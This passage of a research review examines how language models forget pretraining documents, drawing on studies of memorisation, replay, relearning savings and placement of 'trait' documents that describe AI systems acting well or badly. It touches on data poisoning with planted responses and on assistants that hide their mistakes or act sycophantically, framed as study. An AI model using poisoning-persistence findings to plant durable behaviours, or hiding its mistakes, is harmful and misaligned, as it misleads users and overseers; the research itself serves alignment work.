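A lack of contradiction can't be the whole explanation, because models also forget text that is rarely or never contradicted. They forgot the leaked questions, which little in the corpus contradicted, and Chang and colleagues' passages about a government of Mars, which nothing contradicted. Even the planted response weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. Unrelated text can evidently cause forgetting. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which traced memorised sequences through the training of the Pythia models,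 updates from other text weaken the model's memory of repeated sequences, which is why those sequences need so many copies.

So contradicting text probably raises the number of planted documents needed, and its absence may be one reason 250 were enough. A direct test would vary the amount of contradicting text while keeping the number of planted documents fixed. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

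The near-constant count also applies only to the planted response, not to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a larger share of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law in the corrupted share, whose exponent varied with model size and training time.

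### Model size and spare capacity

The idea that larger models forget less dates back at least to *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022). They trained models with up to 13 billion weights on many passes over about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. At one point they trained the model once on a batch of new text, then returned to the usual data and tracked how often the model's top prediction for the next token in that batch was correct. This share fell quickly, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. Repeating the batch raised the baseline by about a percentage point, but the spacing between repeats made almost no difference.

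A permanent baseline would contradict the finding that leaked questions can lose their whole advantage. Bordt and colleagues suspected that the baseline came from the small, repeated dataset, so they changed their own experiment to cycle through the same 100 million tokens after the leak. The advantage then stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Complete forgetting seems to require new text, which pretraining constantly supplies.

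Larger models also have a higher baseline partly because they predict more tokens of any text correctly. Tirumala and colleagues didn't subtract the tokens a model would have predicted correctly without training on the batch, so larger models would have a higher baseline even if they had forgotten the batch completely.

Larger models may forget less because they have more room to store new information without disturbing the old. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with very small models in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at most 3 megabytes for 6 million weights. They pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then trained both on Spanish. To preserve what the models had already learned, they penalized changes in the models' predictions on text the models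 had generated.

The model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the overtrained model could improve at Spanish only if it got worse at English. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but the penalty on changed predictions made a bigger difference than size.

These results concern a whole language learned after pretraining, so they may not apply to a few inserted documents, which would take up very little capacity. But models near capacity may also be more prone to interference during pretraining. If so, training far beyond the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data would weaken a model's memory of an early document, both by adding more updates after it and by leaving less spare capacity to absorb them.

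### Names that fade while the average improves

An average over many tokens can hide the loss of rare facts. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on about 13 billion tokens from the Pile and then on about 49 billion from a similar collection, SlimPajama. During the second stage, the model kept getting better at predicting text from the Pile. They also tested its recall of people, places and other named entities that were common in the Pile but rarer in SlimPajama. They gave the model the 32 tokens before a name and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it generated. Recall dropped sharply when the data changed and recovered slowly.

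The accumulation formula predicts such a drop. When a name becomes rarer, the interval d gets longer and the level falls towards a lower value. Common words and grammar appear just as often in both collections, so the model keeps improving at them, and they dominate the average.

Liao and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting by replaying old text. They mixed the two collections, trained a new model, and every 100 updates inserted a batch of text that it had already seen. Choosing the batch for its similarity to the current text made recall of names slightly worse than no replay. Random choice, with a limit of five replays per text, helped slightly:

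| Training | Names recalled |
|---|---|
| No replay | 0.53% |
| Replay of similar text | 0.46% |
| Random replay | 0.55% |
| Extra training on the test texts themselves | 1.45% |

Random replay closed only about 2% of the gap between no replay and extra training on the test texts. On a test set of roughly 200,000 samples, that is about 45 more names, which could be chance. A replay rate of 1% spread over an entire corpus gives most documents no second exposure. Replay worked better when it was concentrated on a small chosen set. When training returned to the same difficult texts every 1,000 updates and repeated them five times in a row, recall fell after each session but rose over the long run.

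Repeating a large part of the corpus harms the model's overall performance. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the tokens and varied only the number of repeats. An intermediate number reduced performance the most. In the worst case at the largest scale tested, the model was only as good as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computing power. The documents inserted in most forgetting experiments make up far less than 10% of the data, so this effect hardly changes their results.

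### Do inserted documents affect one another?

The accumulation formula treats each document separately, but related documents may strengthen or weaken one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this before running their ten experiments together. They briefly continued training a partly trained OLMo 2 model several times, each time with about 1% of the data coming from a single experiment. After each run, they measured the outcomes of the other experiments as well. None of the others changed detectably, but the method didn't suit the experiment on verbatim memorisation, and short runs could miss effects that build up slowly.

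The same test did find interactions between benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Leaking all the benchmarks at once raised scores by more, on average, than leaking each one alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviours. Documents about one AI assistant would be more like the two ARC benchmarks than like ten unrelated experiments, so their effects could also interact.

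The interactions can be much larger in fine-tuning, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found with their four-digit codes. They trained a model with 20 billion weights to classify bank customers' queries, and paired each code with a customer name. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code appeared four times, and 13.29, the highest possible value, when the data also included codes that appeared more often. The frequently repeated codes may have taught the model the general task of recalling a code from a name, which would make each further code easier to learn. The two conditions also differed in the total number of planted examples, so the cause isn't certain.

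Adding text that doesn't contain the inserted content can still strengthen that content's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples of obsolete bird names, all with the same user name in the prompt. Given general questions with that user name, the models answered like someone from the 19th century at most 10% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 similar examples with modern bird names and other user names, the rate rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another, but stayed low for other users. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast lets the model link the old-fashioned style to the user name instead of to the task. With 100 original examples instead of 600 and the same total amount of data, the rate was only 7.7%. In a related experiment, adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect, as ordinary dilution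 would.

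## Can a document that is no longer recalled still affect later training?

A recall test measures only a model's current outputs, so a passage the model no longer recalls could still affect later training. Suppose a model has forgotten the Tessel passage, so that it gives the passage the same probability as a twin that never saw it and answers questions about Tessel no better. The two models can still have different weights, so the same further update may change their outputs by different amounts.

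A model that has forgotten material might relearn it faster than a model that never saw it, or might retain it longer after relearning it. There is evidence for both effects, but nearly all of it comes from training on much more than one document.

### Savings

In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference savings. For a model, it can be counted in updates:

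savings = 1 − (updates to relearn the material ÷ updates a model that never saw it needs to learn it)

If a model that never saw the Tessel passage needs 50 updates to reach a given score on it, and a model that forgot it needs 40, the savings are 20%. To look for savings from pretraining, researchers would insert the passage early in one run and leave it out of an otherwise identical run. They would continue both runs until the models performed the same on every test of the passage, then train both on it. They would also need to control for familiarity, since a model might learn faster just because it had seen the name Tessel before.

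Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, included such a control in an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. One version of the model learned this fact. A control version learned Myrorak's registry code and that another entity's element is zoridium, so its training data included both words but never linked them. A third version learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts.

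After 100 updates on the new facts, Zhou taught each version the true fact and tracked the log-odds of the right answer among eight candidates, log(p / (1 − p)). Averaged over the first 16 updates, the log-odds rose by 0.177 nats more in the version that had once learned the fact than in the control. The version that had learned a wrong answer showed no advantage over the control, so Zhou found no sign that practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element is enough to speed up learning the true answer. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from practice, because the wrong answer may have slowed that version's learning and hidden it. New facts took just under four updates to reach a probability of 90%, and previously learned facts took about 0.7 fewer, a reduction of 18%.

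However, the forgetting was only partial. When relearning began, the version that had learned the fact was still about 0.4 nats ahead of the control. Zhou subtracted each version's starting level, so the 0.177 nats exclude this head start, and the advantage remained after further adjustments for it. The 18% figure does include the head start, because a model that starts closer to 90% needs less improvement to reach it.

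### A language learned first and then lost

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, tested for savings after a much more complete loss. They used speech recognition models with 109 million weights to imitate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language. In one version, a model trained on transcribing German for its first 8,400 updates and then only on French. To check how much German remained, they connected the part of the model that processes sound to the German text decoder saved before the switch. Within 4,000 updates of French, accuracy fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% that the decoder scored on shuffled input.

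When a model trained on German and then French returned to German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than a model that had trained only on French. It also needed 12.8% fewer than a model that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from the earlier German training itself. The researchers then exchanged groups of layers between the German–French model and the French-only one. The advantage shrank most when they exchanged the first four of the 12 layers, which process sound before the model distinguishes individual speech sounds.

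A falling learning rate can't explain why the early German lasted. The rate rose for 12,000 updates and then stayed constant. The German phase therefore took place entirely during the warm-up, and most of the French updates were larger.

### Fast loss of behaviour, slow loss of representations

Savings may not last indefinitely. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training continues long after a behaviour has disappeared. Most of their experiments used an artificial grammar, in which a root symbol expands into two symbols, each of these into two more, and so on for four levels. In the main version, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. The team pretrained small transformers on the whole grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six, so the models saw the three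 deleted expansions only during pretraining.

The models soon stopped generating the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the input, they still treated it as equivalent to the remaining ones and used it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more updates.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the weights move. Fine-tuning consistently pushes down the probability of the deleted expansions, so the steps add up, and after t updates at learning rate η the weights have moved a distance proportional to η × t. Nothing pushes consistently against the representations of those expansions. Random differences between batches still move the weights, but these steps partly cancel, and the distance grows only as η × √t. The number of updates needed to move a distance D is therefore

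under a consistent push: proportional to D / η

under random drift: proportional to (D / η)²

Dividing the learning rate by ten should make behaviour fade ten times more slowly and representations 100 times more slowly. Curves measured at three learning rates matched both predictions. Strong weight decay made the representations fade sooner.

If traces of pretraining documents fade through the same kind of drift, the sum of the squared learning rates would predict how long they last better than the summed learning rate, which predicted forgetting in Octen-WebGR. The summed learning rate would understate how long the traces last when training at a low learning rate. No one has tested this on documents, and the artificial grammar has a much simpler structure than natural text.

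Luo and colleagues also found that while the representations were intact, a model relearned most levels of the grammar faster than an untrained network learned them. Once the representations had faded, only the root level was still relearned faster. This was a single run, and the comparison with an untrained network overstates how much prior exposure to the relearned material helped, because pretraining had also taught the model the rest of the grammar.

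A test with real text had a better control, a model pretrained only on English. The researchers pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched between English and French from sentence to sentence, then continued on English alone. French disappeared from its output within 100 updates. If French training resumed at that point, the model recovered its French almost at once. After 1,000 or more updates of English, it needed almost as much French training as the control did.

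This saving looks much smaller than the one in the speech models, but the two results may be compatible. "Almost as much" was read from a plot, where a 14% advantage could be hard to see. The speech models also learned German before any other language, while the text model learned French and English together.

### Mixing later training data into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model retains material longer after learning it again if it had seen that material earlier. In one pipeline, they pretrained a model with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on text about music, and finally on text about chemistry. The chemistry training made it forget some of the music text. They varied how much of the music text they mixed into pretraining, from none to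 one full pass. A full pass through the largest music set, 300 million tokens, made up about 3% of pretraining.

The music stage continued until performance on held-out music stopped improving. At that point, models with and without earlier exposure to music predicted it about equally well. After 200 million tokens of chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining predicted music better.

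The models with early music had also seen more music in total, so in a second experiment every model saw each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in the music stage. Moving texts into pretraining made the model worse at music before the chemistry stage but better after it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes. But they also describe retention as improving consistently as the share of music texts in pretraining grows, so a middle division seems best only if performance before the chemistry stage matters too.

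The amount of forgetting also depends on the settings of the final stage. A low learning rate preserves more music but teaches less chemistry. To allow for this, the team trained models with many combinations of settings and plotted loss on chemistry against loss on music. They kept only the models that no other model beat on both measures, which together trace the best available trade-off. Early mixing improved this trade-off, and did so in all four pipelines:

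| Target data, mixed into pretraining | Data that caused forgetting |
|---|---|
| Music | Chemistry |
| Music | Instructions |
| Instructions | Chemistry |
| Instructions | Music |

The models with early exposure also stayed better at predicting web text. In models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 20 billion tokens, early exposure again improved the trade-off for music. It also did so for a newer instruction dataset, Tülu 3, but not noticeably for the same one as before, FLAN. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped further at both sizes when used while teaching the target data. Replaying some web text at that stage helped the smaller model but made little difference to retention in the larger one.

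*Mix Early, Forget Less*, an abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR, is probably an earlier version of this study. It describes the same intervention on domain text and instruction data and the same additional gains from dropout and replay, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Why early mixing might protect what a model learns

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a two-layer linear network. For one feature of the input, x, such a network multiplies x by two weights, a and b, and the product should reach some target s. The gradients of the squared error are

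for a: 2x² × (ab − s) × b

for b: 2x² × (ab − s) × a

If a and b are both zero, both gradients are zero too, and the feature can't develop. In this model, pretraining without music leaves the features that only music uses at zero. Training on music can then improve predictions only by changing features that other text also uses, and later training on chemistry overwrites those changes. If pretraining includes some music, the music-only features develop. Chemistry text doesn't activate them, so x and the gradients are zero, and training on chemistry leaves these features unchanged.

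The protection depends on the assumption that chemistry never activates these features. Real datasets overlap more, and weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, so the model shows how early exposure could help but does not predict how much.

The researchers also looked for the pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They took a version already trained on Tülu 3's instruction examples, fine-tuned it on 52 million tokens of chemistry, and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of the instruction examples. Loss rose less on examples that the original base model had predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-trained model predicted equally well before the chemistry fine-tuning, forgetting was about four times smaller for those the base model had predicted well.

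This result is only a correlation. The base model may have predicted an answer well because pretraining contained similar text, or because the answer was made of common phrases that chemistry text also reinforces. The pattern held within individual sources of examples, so differences between sources don't explain it, but differences in how common the answers' phrasing was still could.

### Which data belong in pretraining?

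In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) studied the benefit immediately after fine-tuning, with no later stage to cause forgetting. They pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, with or without a specialised dataset of about 300 million tokens mixed in. When the dataset made up 5% of the training tokens, the model went through it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same dataset until its performance on held-out text stopped improving.

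| Dataset | Reduction in final loss from early mixing | Pretraining tokens needed without mixing, for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times as many | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times as many | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times as many | 23% |

Mixing also reduced the loss of general knowledge during fine-tuning. Adding web text to the fine-tuning stage did not produce the same benefit. In a translation experiment, early mixing helped most when the rest of the pretraining data contained little of the target language.

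Baek and colleagues advise developers to include specialised data as early as possible, but they found an exception for small datasets. With 30 million tokens of music, a model did better when the music appeared only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining than when it appeared from the start. They attribute this to overfitting from too many repeats. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mixture with 0.1% music across all 200 billion tokens repeated the music as many times, about seven, as one with 1% music in the last 20 billion. Forgetting would also favour the late mixture.

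In both studies, "early" means that the specialised data appeared during pretraining instead of only afterwards. The models saw this data throughout pretraining and then again in a dedicated stage, except where Feng and colleagues put the whole fixed budget into pretraining. Neither study tested data that appeared only near the beginning, so their results don't show that the first tenth of pretraining is a good place for a document.

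### Activations that encode training order

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, can also record when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight model Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each contained questions and answers about different famous people under invented names. They then asked the model what each name meant and averaged the activations for each dataset. Along one direction in the space of activations, the six averages were in the same order as the model's training on the datasets.

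A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell names in the first dataset from names in the last more than 90% of the time, including names it had not seen during its own training. After the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all six datasets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Differences in the size of the activations or the model's confidence did not fully explain how the classifier could tell the names apart.

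When the researchers repeated one dataset at the end, its average moved to the most recent position, so the direction mainly reflects the latest exposure. But some of the original order remained after the mixed training, when every dataset was equally recent. Training order is also detectable in pretrained models after fine-tuning, though there the signal comes from the probability the model assigns to the training text.

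The record was much weaker for individual training examples. When the two stages used different questions about the same people, a classifier identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed the signal completely. The trace that lasted was of names, each of which the model had seen in several questions over five passes. Even that trace may not affect behaviour. The researchers trained the model to report the stage in which it had learned a name, with about 80% accuracy, but they did not show that it uses this information otherwise.

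### From a language to a single document

The best-known evidence that early training can have lasting effects comes from research on critical learning periods, a biological term for early windows in which experience has permanent effects. As Plantinga and colleagues recount, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers on blurred pictures first and sharp ones afterwards. The early blur permanently reduced accuracy, but starting with upside-down pictures did not. Flipping a picture preserves its fine detail, so the lower accuracy seems to come from a failure to learn low-level features that later learning builds on.

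The speech models fit this explanation. Their lasting trace of German was in the earliest layers, with almost none in the later layers, which represent larger units of speech. Models that had started with English also carried part of the trace, which suggests that some of it was general knowledge of how Germanic languages sound. An early document about one company's assistant adds almost nothing to a model's low-level knowledge of language. If the document's distinctive content depends on higher-level representations, later training should overwrite that content more easily than low-level knowledge.

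The amounts of training also differ greatly. The speech models trained only on their first language for thousands of updates, while a web page is a small part of one batch. One example can permanently change a result in a contrived case, as with k-means. But in a small language model, a single early passage had no detectable effect on predictions by the end of training, even though the weights remained different.

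That single-passage experiment did not test relearning, and it would probably have been too small to detect savings. Its invented passage initially gained 0.039 nats per token. If the model relearned the passage in 14.3% fewer updates, as the speech models did, it would be learning about 17% faster, and a second exposure would gain roughly 0.007 nats more than the first. With eight pairs of runs, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.025 nats. Detecting a difference of 0.007 nats would take about 13 times as many pairs, or a design that inserts many unrelated passages into each run and averages over them.

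## What do the forgetting curves predict for documents that describe a trait?

If models forget trait documents the way they forget other texts, a model trained on them only at the start of pretraining should show little of the trait at the end, unless the trait keeps appearing in later text. This prediction extends results from made-up strings and single passages to thousands of documents with a common message, and it rests partly on measurements and partly on assumptions.

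### How a trait corpus differs from a canary

A canary is one arbitrary string that no other text supports or contradicts, and the test looks for that exact string.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built a trait corpus of about 11 billion tokens. They started from 2,671 scenarios in which an AI system could act well or badly, such as designing its own successor. For each scenario, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each model trained on these documents received only one kind, which made up about 1% of its training text. To test for the trait, the researchers described a scenario and had the model choose between two actions. A model could forget the wording of every document and still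 choose the action they describe.

The corpus also contains text about AI other than the trait documents. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to find text about AI or menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.30% of the ordinary pretraining data. After the inserted documents stop, the model keeps training on such text, which may support or contradict the trait.

A trait can draw on representations that the model has already built from other text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits, including sycophancy and humour, in the checkpoints of Olmo 3. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to write text that showed the trait and then text that went against it, and took the difference between its average activations for each. Adding this difference to the activations of a running model makes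 it show more of the trait. Differences extracted after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, already worked, and they still worked on the fully post-trained model.

A canary's digits have no shared representation of this kind. But ordinary text formed the trait directions, so an otherwise identical model trained without the inserted documents would have them too. Having a direction for sycophancy also doesn't determine how sycophantic the assistant is.

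### A rule that a model learned and then lost

The closest thing to a forgetting curve for a trait comes from a study of grammar. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained models with 11.5 million weights on web text for 4,400 updates and tested whether they matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", the model should assign a higher probability to "she" than to "he", even though "he" is more common in the corpus. In one run, the model did so on 94% of new examples by update 925. By update 3,500 it scored near zero, although examples of the rule still appeared in the training data at the same rate. It still scored 100% on sentences such as "Tom cried because", where the correct pronoun is also the more common one.

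The change was not visible in the training loss. The paper's title adapts a term from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), where "ungrokking" means that a network stops generalising when training continues on a smaller dataset. Li and Sreedhar kept the data the same throughout their runs.

The margin, which is the log probability of "she" minus that of "he" after girls' names, tracks how the model lost the rule. In the two web runs where the margin had grown large enough to measure reliably, it fell below zero within 100 updates of the drop in accuracy. The model could still use pronouns, but its general preference for "he" had outweighed the rule. The learning rate had not yet begun to fall and weight decay was zero, so neither a falling learning rate nor the shrinking of old updates can explain the loss.

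Li and Sreedhar argue that support frequency, or how often the training text shows a rule winning, alone determines whether the rule survives. For the pronoun rule, they counted each "she" within 16 tokens of a girl's name. This happened about once every 600 tokens in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and none of the nine web runs. Changing the amount of unique text affected how far accuracy fell, but not whether the rule survived.

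The comparison between the two collections is weak evidence because they differ in many other ways. The planned counter also failed on the web text, where it found no examples with girls' names. A simpler count, adopted after that failure, gave 0.46 supporting examples for every opposing one. Li and Sreedhar also made two advance predictions about how support would rank the rules, and both were wrong.

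Better evidence comes from editing a single collection. They took TinyStories and changed "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel, which turned supporting examples into counterexamples and left everything else alone. Final accuracy on the a/an rule fell with every increase in the dose:

| Supporting examples per counterexample | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 23.4 (unedited) | 96% |
| 0.92 | 67% |
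| 0.47 | 49% |
| 0.32 | 29% |
| 0.11 | 13% |
| 0 | 0% |

Adding supporting examples to web text did not restore the pronoun rule, even at three times their frequency in TinyStories. Li and Sreedhar also put the full TinyStories amount into the first 2,400 updates, before the rule would normally collapse. The three runs ended at 17%, 36% and 66%. The third had reached 100% while the extra examples continued, but fell after they stopped.

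They conclude that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore, but the destructive edit changed text about the names used in the test, while the added examples used other names. The model may have learned the rule for the added names without extending it to the tested ones. Trait documents carry the same risk, because a thousand articles about Tessel might teach a model a lot about Tessel without teaching it much about how AI assistants behave.

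The pronoun rule resembles a trait more than a canary does, because many differently worded sentences teach it, the test uses new sentences, and a more common pattern competes with it. The biggest difference is probably model size. In the public Pythia models, the same rule collapsed most deeply in the smallest model and did not collapse at 410 million weights, so a model with several billion weights would probably keep it. Such a model might still lose a rarer or subtler pattern.

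### Three placements for the same documents

Suppose a developer has trait documents equal to 1% of the training tokens. The developer could put them all in the first or last tenth of training, where they would make up 10% of the text, or spread them evenly throughout.

A prediction requires three assumptions: that the effects of the documents add up, that a shared message fades about as fast as separate texts do, and that the model's behaviour follows their total effect. The last two are guesses, but the first has some support. In the OLMo 2 midtraining experiment, the effect of a paper grew almost in proportion to its number of copies. Chang and colleagues also found that ten paraphrases ended up raising a passage's probability about as much as ten exact copies.

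In the earlier worked case, where the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the averaging formula for AdamW gives updates from the first tenth of training a 1.1% share of the final weights. If the trait documents all appear in that tenth, they make up a tenth of its data, so their share is 0.11%. If they all appear in the last tenth, where updates have a 4.9% share, theirs is 0.49%. If they are spread evenly, they make up 1% of the data throughout training, and their share is 1% of about 99%, or 0.99%. Averaging alone therefore favours even spreading.

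Bergsma and colleagues fitted an age discount to their re-evaluation curves, and applying it reverses the order of the top two placements. If a document's effect is proportional to the depth of the dip at its position, placing the documents in the last tenth of pretraining would be more than four times as effective as spreading them evenly.

A plain exponential curve gives a similar answer. Leaked test questions faded from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model with a forgetting time of about 12,000 updates. Tice and colleagues pretrained models of about the same size for roughly 120,000 updates, or ten forgetting times. At that rate, their models would keep 63% of the gain from documents in the last tenth of pretraining, 10% from evenly spread documents and less than 0.01% from documents in the first tenth.

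| Placement | Averaging alone | Averaging with age discount | Exponential forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 0.11 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Evenly spread | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last tenth | 0.49 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

*Predicted effect on the finished model, relative to even spreading.*

The first column is the least believable, because averaging leaves out interference from later text. Bergsma and colleagues' placement test with computer code also favours the other two columns, since putting the code in the last tenth of training worked better than spreading it evenly under the same kind of learning rate schedule. But putting it in the first tenth still worked better than using no code, although the second and third columns predict that almost none of its effect would remain. A large body of related text apparently leaves some skill behind after the effects of individual batches have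 faded. If traits behave like coding in this respect, early documents describing a trait would have a small lasting effect.

### If midtraining raises the learning rate again

In Tice and colleagues' runs, the learning rate had fallen to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining. Midtraining raised it to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, three quarters of its original peak. To see what such a restart does, add a midtraining stage to the worked case. Let it last a tenth as long as pretraining, start at three quarters of the peak and fall in a straight line to zero. The sum of learning rate × weight decay over the stage is then ½ × 0.75 × 1 = 0.375, so

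share of midtraining in the final weights ≈ 1 − e^(−0.375) ≈ 31%

Under averaging, every pretraining update keeps 69% of its earlier share, so the three placements stay in the same order. Spreading the budget evenly over pretraining now gives it a 0.68% share. Moving the whole budget into midtraining, where it would make up 10% of the text, would raise its share to 3.1%. A tenth of the budget would get 0.31% there, nearly half as much as the full budget spread over pretraining.

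Interference would widen the gap, because the summed learning rate of midtraining in this example is 7.5 times that of the last tenth of pretraining.

### If ordinary text supports the trait

If ordinary text keeps supplying examples of a trait, the trait can persist even if the effect of the inserted documents fades. Under the accumulation formula, examples that arrive at a constant rate hold the trait at a constant level, however long ago the inserted documents appeared. A twin model trained on the same ordinary text without those documents should settle at the same level, so the documents would have made no lasting difference.

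In this case, early documents would matter only if they changed what the model learns from later text. For example, they might lead it to treat the assistant in an ambiguous story as honest.

Early training can affect later learning in this way, at least when there is a lot of it. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image classifiers first on pictures with random labels and then mostly on the real task. These classifiers ended up less accurate than ones that started with the real task, even though they no longer reproduced the early labels well. The gap nearly vanished in large networks. Language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights also ended with a higher loss on English if the first half of their training was code, mathematics, German or Finnish instead of English.

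The language comparison is not quite fair, because the models that started with English saw about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng reply that half the training was largely enough for the loss to settle. In any case, half of training is 50 times the 1% budget in the worked example, so the experiment is little evidence about a budget that small.

A model can also forget information that appears often during training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model's knowledge of facts every 20,000 updates. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together more than 1,000 times between two consecutive tests, the model knew 5.2% at the first test but not at the second.

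### If ordinary text contradicts the trait

When ordinary text shows the opposite behaviour, the trait should fade faster and can end up below neutral. Contradicting documents push the weights in a consistent direction, and in the artificial-grammar experiments, this kind of push removed behaviour far sooner than random drift eroded representations.

Suppose one in ten of the documents on Tice and colleagues' blocklist showed an AI doing the opposite of what the trait documents describe. That would be about 0.9% of the data, almost as much as the trait documents. If the trait documents were spread evenly, the ratio of support to contradiction would be about 1.1. The a/an rule had already weakened at a ratio of 0.92.

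Placing the documents in the first tenth of the run would give a ratio of about 11 there and zero afterward, which should be the worst of the three placements. In the last tenth, the same documents would have to reverse behavior the model had already learned from ordinary text. Li and Sreedhar's failed attempts at restoration give reason to doubt that this always works, although their use of different names may explain the failure.

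The count of contradicting documents may also mislead, because the contradictions can disagree with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* points out that a two-option test favours whichever answer has a single form. If half of the relevant text has assistants admit a mistake and the other half has them hide it in five equally common ways, a model that reproduces these frequencies would give admission 50% and each form of hiding 10%. It would choose admission over any one form of hiding in a two-option question, but would still hide its mistakes half the time when not limited to two options.

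### Why a two-option test can jump or stay flat

Even with a fair pair of options, the score need not follow the fading trait closely. Define the margin for one question as

margin = log probability of the trait's option − log probability of the other option

If the test takes the likelier option as the model's answer, the score changes only when the margin changes sign. A fall in the option's probability from 51% to 49% changes the answer, but a fall from 95% to 60% does not.

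Across many questions, the effect depends on how many margins lie near zero. If the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 nat, raising the average from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the share of trait-like choices from 31% to 69%. Raising it from −3 to −2 raises the share only from 0.1% to 2.3%. Slow, steady fading could therefore look like perfect retention for most of a run and then like a sudden collapse.

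Li and Sreedhar's TinyStories runs include an example of the flat part: the average final margin ranged from 2.36 to 3.68 nats depending on the amount of unique text, yet the rule survived in every run. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes a related problem for multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on these tests depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option on each question, so the average probability of the right answers does not determine the score.

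The margins are easy to record when two-choice dilemmas are scored from log probabilities, as Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* because their models often hedged or refused when answering freely. A study of placement could report the average margin next to the share of choices to show whether a sudden change in the score reflects a sudden change in the model.

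### Predictions that an experiment could refute

Most timing experiments vary when the documents start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), for instance, introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. If the documents keep coming until the end, an early start can't show how long early documents last. A direct test would insert them only in the first tenth, stop, and compare the model with a twin at regular checkpoints. The forgetting curves then make several predictions:

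- The margin rises above the twin's while the documents are arriving and falls back towards it afterwards. By the end, the early documents have at most about a ninth of the effect of the same documents spread evenly. If they kept half, even the most generous column in the table would be wrong.
- Without a restart in midtraining, documents in the last tenth beat evenly spread ones. Averaging alone predicts the reverse. With a restart, documents placed in midtraining beat both.
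- The effect of early documents fades even with weight decay set to zero, as the pronoun rule did.
- If ordinary text supports the trait, the model and its twin both keep it, at the same level. A lasting gap between them would mean that early documents had changed what the model learned from later ones.
- Adding contradicting text after the first tenth makes the early documents' effect fade faster than adding the same amount of unrelated text does.
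- The trait fades about as fast as the model's memory of the individual documents. If the margin outlasts their raised log probability by a wide stretch of training, a shared message is more durable than the texts that carried it, and forgetting curves for single passages are a poor guide to traits.

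## What happened when trait documents were placed at different stages?

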